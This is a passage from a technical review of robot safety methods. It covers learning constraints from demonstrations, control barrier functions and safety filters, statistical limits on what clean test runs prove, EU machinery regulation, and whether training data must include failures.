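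The cells that pass the test are forbidden, provided the forbidden region is at least one step thick. The true constraint is always among the solutions, so a cell that every solution forbids must belong to it. But a robot that avoided only these cells could still drive through the gaps between them. Chou and colleagues can fill the gaps by preferring solutions in which neighbouring cells have the same label, but the cells marked as forbidden are then no longer guaranteed to be so. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) applies the same inference to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. It simulates random inputs and treats any that would have scored better than the demonstration on the task objective as violations.

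### The most likely constraint

Another way to choose between the remaining explanations is to ask which makes the demonstrations least surprising. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an expert usually prefers better trajectories but sometimes takes worse ones. The probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

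P(ξ) = e^{R(ξ)} / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^{R} over all permitted trajectories. A new constraint removes trajectories from Z, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

If the only routes across the example floor are the straight, top and bottom ones, with rewards of −4, −6 and −6, an expert under no constraint would take the top route 11% of the time. Forbidding the centre cell raises this to 50%. Also forbidding a cell in the bottom row raises it to 100%, so the calculation favours adding this second constraint even though there may be no reason for it.

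Scobee and Sastry recognise that, without a limit, the most likely constraint is the one that forbids everything the expert did not do. Their algorithm therefore adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit by less than a threshold, for which they mostly used 0.1. They measure fit by KL divergence, which is how far predicted behaviour is from observed behaviour. If every demonstration of the first task takes the top route, forbidding the centre improves the fit by 1.55 and forbidding the bottom by another 0.69, so the algorithm would accept both constraints. If experts chose at random between equally good routes, ten trips along the top would be good evidence that something was wrong with the bottom. But people also repeat routes out of habit, and a single trip along the bottom would overturn the conclusion.

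The team also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the walkers' ordinary preferences from recordings made without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, but the squares it marked made the missed ones unlikely to be visited. It also marked three clear squares as blocked. A lower threshold might have captured the whole obstacle but could have marked more clear squares.

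The method cannot learn a rule if even one demonstration breaks it. That would be a problem with recordings like those of Balaji and colleagues, whose operators often caused damage when they could not see the health bars.

### Several tasks, one constraint

Cells are impractical for a robot whose state includes dozens of joint angles and speeds. Kim and colleagues use neural networks instead, and set up the learning as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. Each player is a training procedure. The policy player trains a policy to collect as much reward as it can under the current guess at the constraint. The constraint player compares the states that this policy visits with those that the expert visits, and revises the guess to penalise the policy as much as possible relative to the expert. The two take turns. For a single task, the objective is

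max_c max_{λ≥0} min_π [ J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ],

where π_E is the expert's policy, r the known reward, c the candidate constraint and λ a multiplier like the one in constrained RL. J(π, f) is the total of f that policy π can expect in a run.

Kim and colleagues prove that training under at least one of the constraints produced during the game yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint at most slightly more. This excess shrinks as the game goes on. The expert does not have to be optimal. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to a simulated expert's actions, they did not recover the constraint exactly, but the trained policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

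That result covers only the task in the demonstrations. A constraint learned from a single task may forbid far too much in a new one. RL algorithms commonly reward a policy for acting somewhat randomly, so the policy eventually visits every state it can reach, and the constraint player gains by forbidding each state the expert didn't visit. Given only the first demonstration on the example floor, it would forbid the whole bottom row and all three cells in the middle.

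With K tasks, the objective becomes a sum over the tasks, with a separate policy for each but one constraint for all of them:

max_c Σ_k min_{π_k} max_{λ_k≥0} [ J(π_E,k, r_k − λ_k c) − J(π_k, r_k − λ_k c) ].

The constraint player now does worse if it forbids a state that any of the experts uses. The second demonstration removes two of the middle cells from the forbidden set, and an expert with a reason to drive along the bottom row would remove that row too.

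Recovering the constraint exactly would take an unrealistic variety of experts. The proof requires as many different experts as there are pairs of states and actions, which is 60 for a floor with 15 cells and four moves. Each expert must be optimal and must be giving up some reward because of the constraint, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong goal, because a robot needs an accurate constraint only where pursuing reward in its tasks could lead it. They prove that enough tasks drawn at random from a distribution yield a constraint that works nearly as well as the expert's on new tasks from that distribution. The guarantee is an average over tasks, so a rare task could still be dangerous, as with a limit on average cost.

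Their main experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten tasks that led from the left side to different cells in the right-hand column. In the training simulator the robot could walk through the walls, so only the demonstrations indicated where the walls were. A network trained on one task predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs, by average or by maximum, also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze.

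### Recovering the point of no return

The constraint learned in the maze looked like the walls, but it should look different for a robot that cannot stop quickly. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the unavoidable-failure set (the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure) instead of the failure set.

The analysis begins with a lemma about two experts with the same objective. One avoids only the failure set, and the other avoids the whole unavoidable-failure set, which contains the failure set. The lemma states that the same policies are optimal for both, since the first expert can avoid failure only by staying out of the larger set too. In the braking example, "never touch the wall" and "never be closer than your stopping distance" produce identical driving.

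The theorem concerns the first round of the game. There is no constraint yet, so the learner's policy wanders everywhere, including into the wall. The constraint player then trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives state s the score

c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. The score is finite wherever both go. Where only the learner goes, the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. The states with infinite scores form the learned constraint.

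The learned constraint matches the unavoidable-failure set exactly only if the expert visits every other state at least occasionally. The theorem ensures this by assuming that the expert is rewarded for randomness as well as for the task. It also assumes a perfect solver. A real driver who always starts braking 0.5 m from the wall leaves no data at full speed between 0.5 m and 0.25 m, so the learned boundary would lie at 0.5 m. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of many tasks can fill such gaps.

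The team tested the result on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle with a radius of 1. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. Experts trained with RL demonstrated about 200 combinations of start and goal for each version. The team then calculated the true unavoidable-failure sets numerically and compared them with the learned constraints. Both the true set and the learned constraint were close to the obstacle itself for the agile car and visibly larger for the less agile one. They didn't match perfectly, which the team attributes to gaps in the demonstrations. The team suggests that earlier researchers believed they were recovering the obstacle because their robots were usually agile.

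This is consistent with the guarantee of Chou and colleagues, because the cells their method marks as certainly forbidden lie inside the failure set. The failure set and the unavoidable-failure set both explain the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues keep only the cells common to all explanations, whereas the classifier marks everything the expert avoided. Scobee and Sastry deliberately build the larger, unavoidable-failure set. Their algorithm forbids any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions, and repeats this until there are no more such actions to forbid.

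The larger set is the useful one for a safety filter. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then train a filter on the labels. On four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, the filter did about as well as one trained on the correct labels. They warn that the learned set becomes too large if something other than safety makes the expert depart from the controller they assume. Their simulated experts did not do this, so the tests do not show how much it matters.

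### Moving the boundary to another robot

The unavoidable-failure set depends on the robot's brakes as well as on the wall. Suppose the demonstrations come from the braking robot, which stops from 1 m/s in 0.25 m, and that they cover every safe state. The learned boundary at that speed lies 0.25 m from the wall. An engineer uses this boundary as a safety filter on a heavier robot that brakes half as hard, at 1 m/s², and needs 0.5 m to stop. The filter doesn't apply the brakes until this robot is 0.25 m from the wall, so the robot hits the wall at about 0.71 m/s.

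The crash happens because the engineer reused the boundary as a braking point. Using RL to train the heavier robot, with its own brakes, never to enter the learned set would prevent the crash, because the policy would have to start braking at 0.5 m to avoid crossing the boundary. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint learned from an extremely agile robot transfers well in this way, since it is just the obstacle. A constraint learned from a moderately agile robot can make a clumsier one too cautious, because the clumsier robot has to avoid every state from which it would inevitably enter the other robot's set, even if it could still have missed the obstacle. In straight-line braking, there is no extra caution.

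A constraint learned from a clumsy robot makes an agile one keep more distance than it needs. For example, a boundary learned from the heavier robot would keep the original robot 0.5 m from the wall at 1 m/s, though it needs only 0.25 m. Retraining the original robot cannot fix this, because the constraint would still forbid it from moving closer. In a narrow corridor, the constraint might leave no permitted path.

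Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints rule out. If three robots approached a wall at 1 m/s and could brake at 1, 2 and 4 m/s², their constraints would begin 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 m from the wall, so the shared forbidden region would be 0.125 m deep. It would shrink to the wall only if one of the robots could stop instantly. Qadri and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal.

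### What the inference takes for granted

All of these methods compare the expert's behaviour with better alternatives, so they require knowledge of the expert's objective. Suppose the middle row of the example floor is carpeted, and the expert avoids it because wheels roll slowly on carpet. An algorithm that judges paths only by their number of moves will wrongly infer that the carpet is forbidden.

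Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, learn preferences and constraints together. Their algorithm sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with similar preferences, estimates each group's preferences, and forbids a state only if doing so raises the combined likelihood of all the groups' demonstrations. They tested it on a six-by-six grid with ten demonstrations from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. Neither expert entered the water, and the algorithm correctly forbade it, but it also forbade several ordinary cells that neither expert had reason to visit. The researchers still had to supply the list of terrain types an expert might care about.

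Experts must also be close to optimal, or a pointless detour will look like evidence of an obstacle. Chou and colleagues allow for an expert whose cost c is up to a fraction δ above the best possible. A trajectory then counts as forbidden only if it costs less than c/(1 + δ). On the example floor, the detour costs 6. If the expert might be 50% worse than optimal, only routes that cost less than 4 would count as forbidden. There are no such routes, so the demonstration gives no evidence of an obstacle. For human drivers in a simulator, the team treated trajectories that cost less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe, and reduced the probability steadily to zero for those between 90% and 100%. The errors were larger than in any of their other experiments.

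Another approach avoids committing to a single constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, score each action by a mixture of expected reward and the estimated safety of the states involved, and train a policy on the scores. They aim to balance caution against high-reward trajectories that may include unsafe steps, which is hard to accept if an unsafe step means hitting someone.

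### Learning a constraint without unsafe data

Kim and colleagues' method needs a simulator in which the policy player can break the constraint. Other methods learn from fixed recordings but need some that may contain violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone, though it still requires a known reward.

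The method first uses the demonstrations to train a network that predicts the robot's next state. It then takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, adds random noise to the expert's actions to make 64 variations, and predicts where each would lead. It scores each variation by its reward over those steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come. Without that estimate, a walking robot that lunged forward and fell over would look like an improvement. The constraint network learns to label a variation as forbidden if it scores higher than the expert's own actions.

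Zhang and colleagues prove that this is justified if the expert is optimal and the predictions and estimates are exact. If a variation with a higher score were permitted, the expert would not be optimal. In practice, 92% to 100% of the selected variations contained a real violation, depending on the task.

The method does not label variations that score no better than the expert, so it does not treat a state as forbidden merely because the expert had no use for it. This handles the problem of the bottom row better than forbidding every unvisited state, but only partly solves it, because the network still gives some output for unlabelled states. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on the variations alone, it rejected every transition in a separate set of recordings, including many safe ones.

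They therefore add a second training signal, based on the conditions that hold at a constrained optimum. Leaving out the terms for the robot's motion, these are

∇r = λ∇c, with λ ≥ 0, c ≤ 0 and λc = 0.

Away from the boundary, λ is zero and no small change in the expert's behaviour should increase the reward. If a small change would increase it, the expert must be at the boundary, held back by the constraint. The network was too permissive in four of five tasks when trained on this signal alone. Using both signals gave the most accurate results, but the network was still too cautious in all five tasks. For a hopping robot, for example, it accepted 24% of the recorded transitions, when 45% were safe.

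In four simulated mazes, the team compared the learned forbidden region with the true one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. This ratio averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received recordings with possible violations. A robot that planned its route with the new method's map spent 4% to 9% of its time steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the robot spent up to 6% of its time steps there because the controller cut across corners. The team compared the regions at zero speed, where the failure set and the unavoidable-failure set coincide, so this comparison does not show which set the network learned.

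The other experiments used simulated walking and running robots. The table gives the number of steps in a 1,000-step run that violated the constraint, averaged over ten training runs.

| Robot | What the constraint forbids | ICSDICE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | Moving forward too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged | Turning its joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged hopper | Bending its foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 |
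| Two-legged runner | Going behind a fixed line | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker | Moving forward too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The improvement was smallest, at 35%, for the fixed line, which is the only constraint that resembles a wall. That robot's reward depends on speed, and a change in its actions takes several steps to affect its position. None of the selected variations had crossed the line after one step, but 83% were behind it at the end of the stretch. The network learns from the average over the whole stretch, so it may also mark some of the harmless steps before the crossing as unsafe.

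"Without unsafe data" applies only to learning the constraint. To train the walking and running policies, the team used another 200,000 transitions from imperfect policies, after removing those that the learned constraint rejected. The method also depends heavily on the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a learned approximation, there were about two to six times as many violations. Training the approximation to match the true reward's slope as well as its value reduced violations, but that requires knowing the true reward.

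Imperfect experts also remain a problem. In a simpler test, the team told the algorithm that the constraint was a line at an unknown position and gave it one demonstration per robot. The true position was −3.0. The algorithm estimated −2.98 for the two-legged runner and −2.05 for a four-legged robot, whose demonstration met the conditions for an optimum less closely. The second error would keep the robot almost one unit further from the line than necessary, but the method does not ensure that errors are on the safe side.

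## Constraints set by engineers

A robot doesn't need to infer a constraint from demonstrations if an engineer can already write it down. For example, a speed limit based on stopping distance works near walls the robot has never encountered, regardless of which policy controls the robot. Supporters of engineered constraints also distrust experience as evidence of safety, because serious harm should be so rare that even a long record provides little information about it.

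### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot finishes n independent test runs without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the 95% upper confidence bound on a robot's collision rate as 13.9% after 20 trials without a collision and 5.8% after 50. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 collision-free trials. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or 500 hours of testing at one minute per trial. If the robot collides once during testing, the same bound takes about 47,000 trials in total.

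A collision rate of 1 in 10,000 trips may still be too high. A company with 1,000 delivery robots, each making 100 trips a day, would have ten collisions a day. Yet a 20-trip test would have no collisions 99.8% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. *Physical AI* warns that shared setups, operators or continuous operation can make robot trials correlated. Suppose the 300 clean runs were ten runs in each of 30 rooms, and the room alone determines whether the robot crashes. The runs then count as only 30 trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

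A policy update weakens the evidence because the bound applies only to the policy that produced the record. Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), notes that the figure for 20 trials assumes a fixed protocol, and it lists a rise in failures after a policy release among the problems a robot fleet can have. Retraining can change any of a network's outputs, so an update meant to improve grasping may also change how closely the arm passes a shelf. The new policy probably resembles the old one, so the old runs are still some evidence about it, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much. Retesting is slow even for large changes, since telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

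A new setting causes a similar problem. Suppose the 300 clean runs took place in a warehouse without glass doors, and the robot then moves to an office where one trip in ten passes a glass door. The clean runs give no upper bound on how often the robot hits glass, so the overall collision rate could be as high as 11%.

Engineers don't have to retest every part of an engineered constraint when a robot's policy changes. For example, the calculation that a robot can stop in time depends on its brakes and the measured distance, so it still holds after a policy update, and engineers don't have to repeat the brake tests. They do have to test the brakes and sensors initially, and can test each part separately, but a camera that misses an obstacle once in 10,000 trips is as hard to catch in testing as a policy that hits one that often.

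### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a boundary that the robot must not cross into a limit on how fast it may approach. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it, and requires

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Cai, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Human-to-Humanoid Motion Imitation Using Control Barrier Functions*, define h as the distance between two bodies minus a safety margin. With a distance of d metres, a margin of 0.1 m and α = 2, a robot approaching a wall must obey

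speed ≤ 2(d − 0.1).

At 0.4 m from the wall, the limit is 0.6 m/s. At 0.2 m it is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.1 m the robot has to stop. A robot that always drove at the limit would go from 0.4 m to 0.14 m in one second, then creep towards 0.1 m without ever reaching it. If something pushed it to 0.05 m, the limit would be −0.1 m/s, so it would have to back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. A larger α lets the robot brake later. With α = 4, the limit at 0.4 m would be 1.2 m/s.

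The limit protects a robot only if the robot can brake hard enough to follow it. Following this limit requires a deceleration, in m/s², of twice the current speed in m/s. The robot in the braking example can brake at 2 m/s², so it can follow the limit from speeds up to 1 m/s. At 3 m/s, the limit first applies 1.6 m from the wall, but the robot needs 2.25 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s.

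The formal definition rules out such cases by requiring that some available command always satisfies the condition. For the braking robot, an engineer can meet this requirement by also subtracting the stopping distance:

h = d − 0.1 − v²/(2a).

Full braking then keeps h constant, so the robot always has a permitted command. The new boundary is the edge of the unavoidable-failure set plus a 10 cm margin. For a robot arm with many joints, a suitable function is much harder to find. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *X-Safe* that the candidate functions people design for arms come without a proof that the arm can stay within the boundary.

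### Correcting a proposed action

A safety filter can enforce the barrier condition while changing the policy's command as little as possible. If the policy proposes velocity u, the filter finds the velocity v that

minimises ‖v − u‖² subject to ∇h·v ≥ −αh.

Here ∇h is the direction in which h increases fastest, which for a wall is straight away from it. If u already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it adds

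(−αh − ∇h·u) ∇h/‖∇h‖².

Suppose the robot is 0.4 m from the wall and the policy outputs a velocity of 1 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s along it. At this distance the robot may approach at no more than 0.6 m/s, so the filter adds 0.4 m/s directly away from the wall. The robot still moves along the wall at 0.5 m/s.

With several obstacles or moving joints, the robot must satisfy many conditions at once, and a numerical solver has to find the correction. Cai and colleagues use such a solver for a humanoid robot that copies the arm movements of a person on camera. They represent the robot and the person by seven capsules each (cylinders with rounded ends) and apply the condition to pairs of capsules. In simulation, the filter kept the robot's arms clear of its own body and of the person in two scenarios where copying without the filter did not.

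The filter treats the person as stationary during each control step, so it can fail if the person is moving. Suppose someone walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s. Under the example rule, the filter requires the robot to retreat at only 0.2 m/s even at the moment of contact, so it cannot prevent the collision. Including the person's velocity in ḣ would help if the robot can measure that velocity and retreat fast enough.

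### Training with the filter on

A policy that relies on a filter may never learn the constraint itself. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the filter during simulated training to train a policy that can work without it afterwards. Removing the filter also avoids running it on real hardware, where noisy estimates of the robot's state make it less reliable.

The policy proposes a velocity u, the filter corrects it to v, and the simulated robot moves at v. The training reward then includes

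min(∇h·u + αh, 0) + exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²) − 1.

The first term is the amount by which the proposal broke the barrier condition. The rest is a penalty for the size of the correction. This penalty is zero if the filter changed nothing and is at most one point. In the example above, the first term is −0.4. With σ = 0.5, the value used in the navigation task, the correction penalty is 0.47 points. The policy therefore loses reward for a dangerous proposal even though the filter prevented the crash.

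Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no protection, presumably because it had learned to rely on the corrections. The policy trained with both the filter and the reward seems to have learned avoidance mostly from the reward, since adding the filter raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The filter did speed up learning and prevent violations during training. When the team added random noise to the robot's motion, the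 gap between the policies running without a filter widened, with success rates of 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the reward alone.

Removing the filter still raised failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000 runs. It also removes the mathematical guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove that the filter keeps h close to or above zero when the simulator moves in small time steps, typically 0.01 seconds or less. The proof assumes a simplified robot that adopts any commanded velocity instantly, and it applies only while the filter is correcting the robot.

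The team also trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it on the real robot without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, while with a policy trained without the barrier terms, it caught its feet and stumbled. The team does not give collision rates for these tests.

### A probabilistic guarantee for robot arms

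Even a simple obstacle such as a box rules out a complicated set of joint angles for a robot arm, and no short formula describes that set. X-Safe, released in June 2026, therefore tests many nearby arm positions in a simulated copy of the scene before each action instead of using a barrier function.

The system starts with the region of all joint positions the arm could reach in one step. It picks 1,024 positions from this region at random and checks each for collisions. If too many collide, it removes the parts of the region that contain them and samples again, for up to 12 rounds.

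Once a region passes, the filter shortens the proposed action without changing its direction. Suppose a joint can move up to 1° in one step, but the safe region extends only 0.4° in that direction. The filter multiplies every action in that direction by 0.4, so a proposed 1° becomes 0.4° and a proposed 0.3° becomes 0.12°, even though 0.3° was already inside the region. The arm therefore slows near obstacles. If no region passes in time, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the middle of the last region found.

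The guarantee is that, with 99.5% confidence, at most 2% of a region that passes is in collision. It depends on several assumptions:

- The collision checker has accurate shapes for the arm and the objects.
- The system knows where every object is.
- Objects stay still while the arm moves, although the system can update the scene between movements.
- The chosen action is equally likely to fall anywhere in the safe region.

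The last assumption is needed because a policy could otherwise keep choosing actions in the 2% that collide. Beaudin and colleagues consider it reasonable because the arm takes only one action from each region. They also check extra points around the intended movement.

The measured results are better evidence than the guarantee, which is weak over a whole run even if the assumptions hold. A 2% chance of collision at each step gives an 87% chance of at least one collision in 100 independent steps. The confidence also falls by the allowed error of 0.5% for each region, reaching zero after 200 regions. The experiments also used 1,024 samples, whereas the published formula gives about 2,100 with these settings if its logarithm is the usual natural one.

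The main simulated test had a Franka arm pick a can out of a cluttered bin and put it in another. One of the methods compared was RAIL, an earlier filter that uses a simplified model of the arm.

| Version | Success | Time steps in collision | Average length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 steps |
| With RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 steps |
| With X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 steps |

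X-Safe nearly eliminated contact and reduced success much less than RAIL did. Contact still occurred in 0.04% of steps, or dozens of steps across 200 runs, and Beaudin and colleagues do not report how many runs contained a collision.

For a hardware test, the team trained a policy for a different arm, the UFactory xArm7, on 100 demonstrations without obstacles, then put a cylinder in its usual path. Without X-Safe, the arm hit something in all 25 runs and succeeded in 52%. With X-Safe, it hit nothing in 25 runs and succeeded in 44%, though successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. It also hit nothing in 20 runs where a camera estimated the cylinder's position and the filter treated the cylinder as 2 mm larger. X-Safe clearly reduced collisions, but 25 runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 11%.

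### Steering a policy that never saw an obstacle

Engineers can also supply the constraint while a policy is choosing its actions. *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) does this for policies trained on 50 obstacle-free demonstrations per task. A diffusion policy refines its actions over several rounds. After each round, the method predicts the gripper's path, checks it against a map of the obstacles and pushes any part inside an obstacle outwards.

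Each action in these policies is a displacement from the previous target, so the position after step i is the starting position plus the first i displacements. Changing an early displacement moves every later position. If hᵢ is the gradient of the obstacle cost at position i, the correction to displacement j is

gⱼ = −Σ hᵢ, summed over all i ≥ j.

Suppose only the third of four positions lies inside an obstacle, and the required push is 1 cm to the left. Point-wise guidance, used in earlier methods, moves only the third position, by 1 cm. The new method adds 1 cm to each of the first three displacements, so the four positions move left by 1, 2, 3 and 3 cm, and the path starts to bend before it reaches the obstacle. The policy then refines the altered path in the next round, which helps keep the path directed at the goal.

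The team ran seven scenarios on a real Franka arm, with 20 trials of each method per scenario. The table shows the number of trials in which the arm completed the task without touching an obstacle. In the first four rows, the task was to move a cube across a tabletop.

| Scenario | New guidance | Same policy, no guidance | Point-wise guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Two obstacles | 16 | 0 | 1 |
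| Three obstacles | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Four obstacles | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Pouring | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Inserting a pen | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Putting a sock in a drawer | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Total, of 140 | 105 | 0 | 8 |

The point-wise version used a separate policy that outputs absolute positions, and that policy succeeded in 4 of 140 trials without guidance. The two versions also modelled obstacles differently. When both used the same obstacle model, the new guidance still succeeded in 14 more of 20 one-obstacle trials than the point-wise version.

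The policy that scored 0 of 140 with obstacles had succeeded in at least 18 of 20 trials on every task without them. The demonstrations had therefore taught it the tasks, and the obstacle avoidance came from the engineers' map. The comparison doesn't show how well the policy would have done if the demonstrations had included obstacles.

Wang and colleagues measured the obstacles by hand and tuned the strength of the guidance for each scenario. The guidance worked only in the horizontal plane and applied only to a reference point on the gripper, so it could not stop the elbow from hitting something. The penalty is zero outside the mapped obstacle, so engineers can add clearance only by mapping the obstacle as larger than it is. The method cannot guarantee that the arm avoids collisions, because nothing checks the final path before the arm follows it. The success rate fell to 40% with four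 obstacles, although the reported totals do not separate collisions from other failures such as dropped objects.

### Where engineered constraints fall short

Researchers who favour learning reply that these methods work best when the hard part, knowing where everything is and how it moves, is already solved. Under the example speed limit, a sensor that overestimates distance by 10 cm uses up the whole margin, and the robot can creep up to the wall. If the sensor misses a glass door, the filter has no constraint to enforce there. Pham and colleagues found that missed obstacles caused most of the collisions that still occurred with their navigation guard.

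In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) present a method that restricts the commands available to a policy as it nears a constraint, both during training and in use. In 25 trials, a real robot delivered a cup beside a person who was looking at a phone. It never hit the person, and it avoided spills in 96% of trials. They call this "100% safety", but 25 trials without a collision are too few to establish that. A motion-capture system tracked the person throughout, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs perfect perception and a controller that follows commands very accurately. Even in simulation, training on this task produced about nine collisions over two million steps.

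Like recovery policies, filters can leave a robot stuck. Suppose the goal lies directly behind a wide post and the policy drives straight towards the goal. The minimal correction reduces the forward speed but adds no sideways movement, so the robot stops 10 cm from the post and stays there. X-Safe had a similar problem on hardware, where the policy pushed the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback controller pushed it back. In simulation, stopping the arm instead of moving it away from obstacles reduced success from 66% to 44%.

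Training with the constraint in place may help, since the policy can learn routes that the constraint allows. When Liu and colleagues applied their constraints to a hand-written controller that headed straight for the goal, it got stuck near tables and shelves, and policies trained under the same constraints did better. But the hand-written controller did better in a room with another moving robot, because the other robot's movement kept it from getting stuck. Beaudin and colleagues also suggest training policies with X-Safe switched on.

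Some harms have no simple formula. Beaudin and colleagues say that X-Safe would need a new, fast check before it could prevent spills. An engineer could limit a cup's tilt and acceleration, but the right limits depend on how full the cup is and what is in it. The image-based filter of Nakamura and colleagues instead learned from labelled examples to predict spills.

### What safety rules require of learned controllers

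The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, includes rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". According to the official text on EUR-Lex, such a system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep it for one year, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

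According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess self-evolving components that use machine learning to provide safety functions. A hand-written filter would presumably be exempt even if it checked a learned policy, which would give manufacturers a reason to keep the safety function separate from the policy.

International standards also rely on engineered limits. iTeh Standards' *Robotics* lists emergency stops, force limits, software limits on motion, and monitoring of the robot's speed and distance from people in its catalogue entry for ISO 10218-1:2025, the standard for industrial robots.

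Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, report that in May 2026 the EU exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead.

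## Whether the training data must contain failures

Researchers disagree about whether a robot can learn the limits of safe behaviour from safe examples alone, or whether the data must also include unsafe behaviour. For example, a robot that learns from data may need a recording of a crash to learn a speed limit that an engineer could simply write down.

### What each side predicts

Suppose recordings show the braking robot stopping safely from 1 m/s after braking at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 m from the wall. The last safe braking point could be anywhere between the wall and 0.3 m. One recorded crash after braking at 0.2 m narrows the range to 0.2–0.3 m. Further safe stops can only reduce the upper limit of that range, so raising the lower limit requires more crashes.

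Supporters of imitation can reply that the robot doesn't need to know the exact point. If it always brakes by 0.3 m, it is safe wherever the point lies. On this view, adding failures should make little difference once the data contain enough careful demonstrations, including recoveries from small errors.

Supporters of failure data expect that a robot will eventually encounter situations its demonstrations didn't cover and be unable to tell which actions are dangerous. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) argue in *Learning to Fly by Crashing* that human pilots never fly drones into avoidable obstacles, so policies trained on their flights do badly outside the demonstrated paths. On this view, including failures in the training data should reduce collisions even when careful demonstrations are plentiful, and most of all in unfamiliar places.

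### Failures that train only the value function

*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) is the most direct test. It compares four ways of training a navigation policy for a simulated robot that is 40 cm wide, drives at up to 0.5 m/s and has a laser scanner but no map. The team recorded an existing RL policy driving the robot around a cluttered room and kept 200,000 steps, 90% from successful runs and 10% from runs that ended in a collision. Runs lasted at most 200 steps, so the 20,000 steps from failed runs include at least 100 collisions.

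One policy cloned the successful runs. The other three used an offline RL method called implicit Q-learning, which first learns the value Q(s, a) of each action and the value V(s) of each state. The policy then imitates recorded actions, giving each one the weight

exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

With β set to 1, an action worth one point more than its state's value gets a weight of 2.7, and an action worth two points less gets 0.14. The weight is never negative, so if failures are simply mixed into the data, the policy still imitates the actions that led to crashes, though less strongly.

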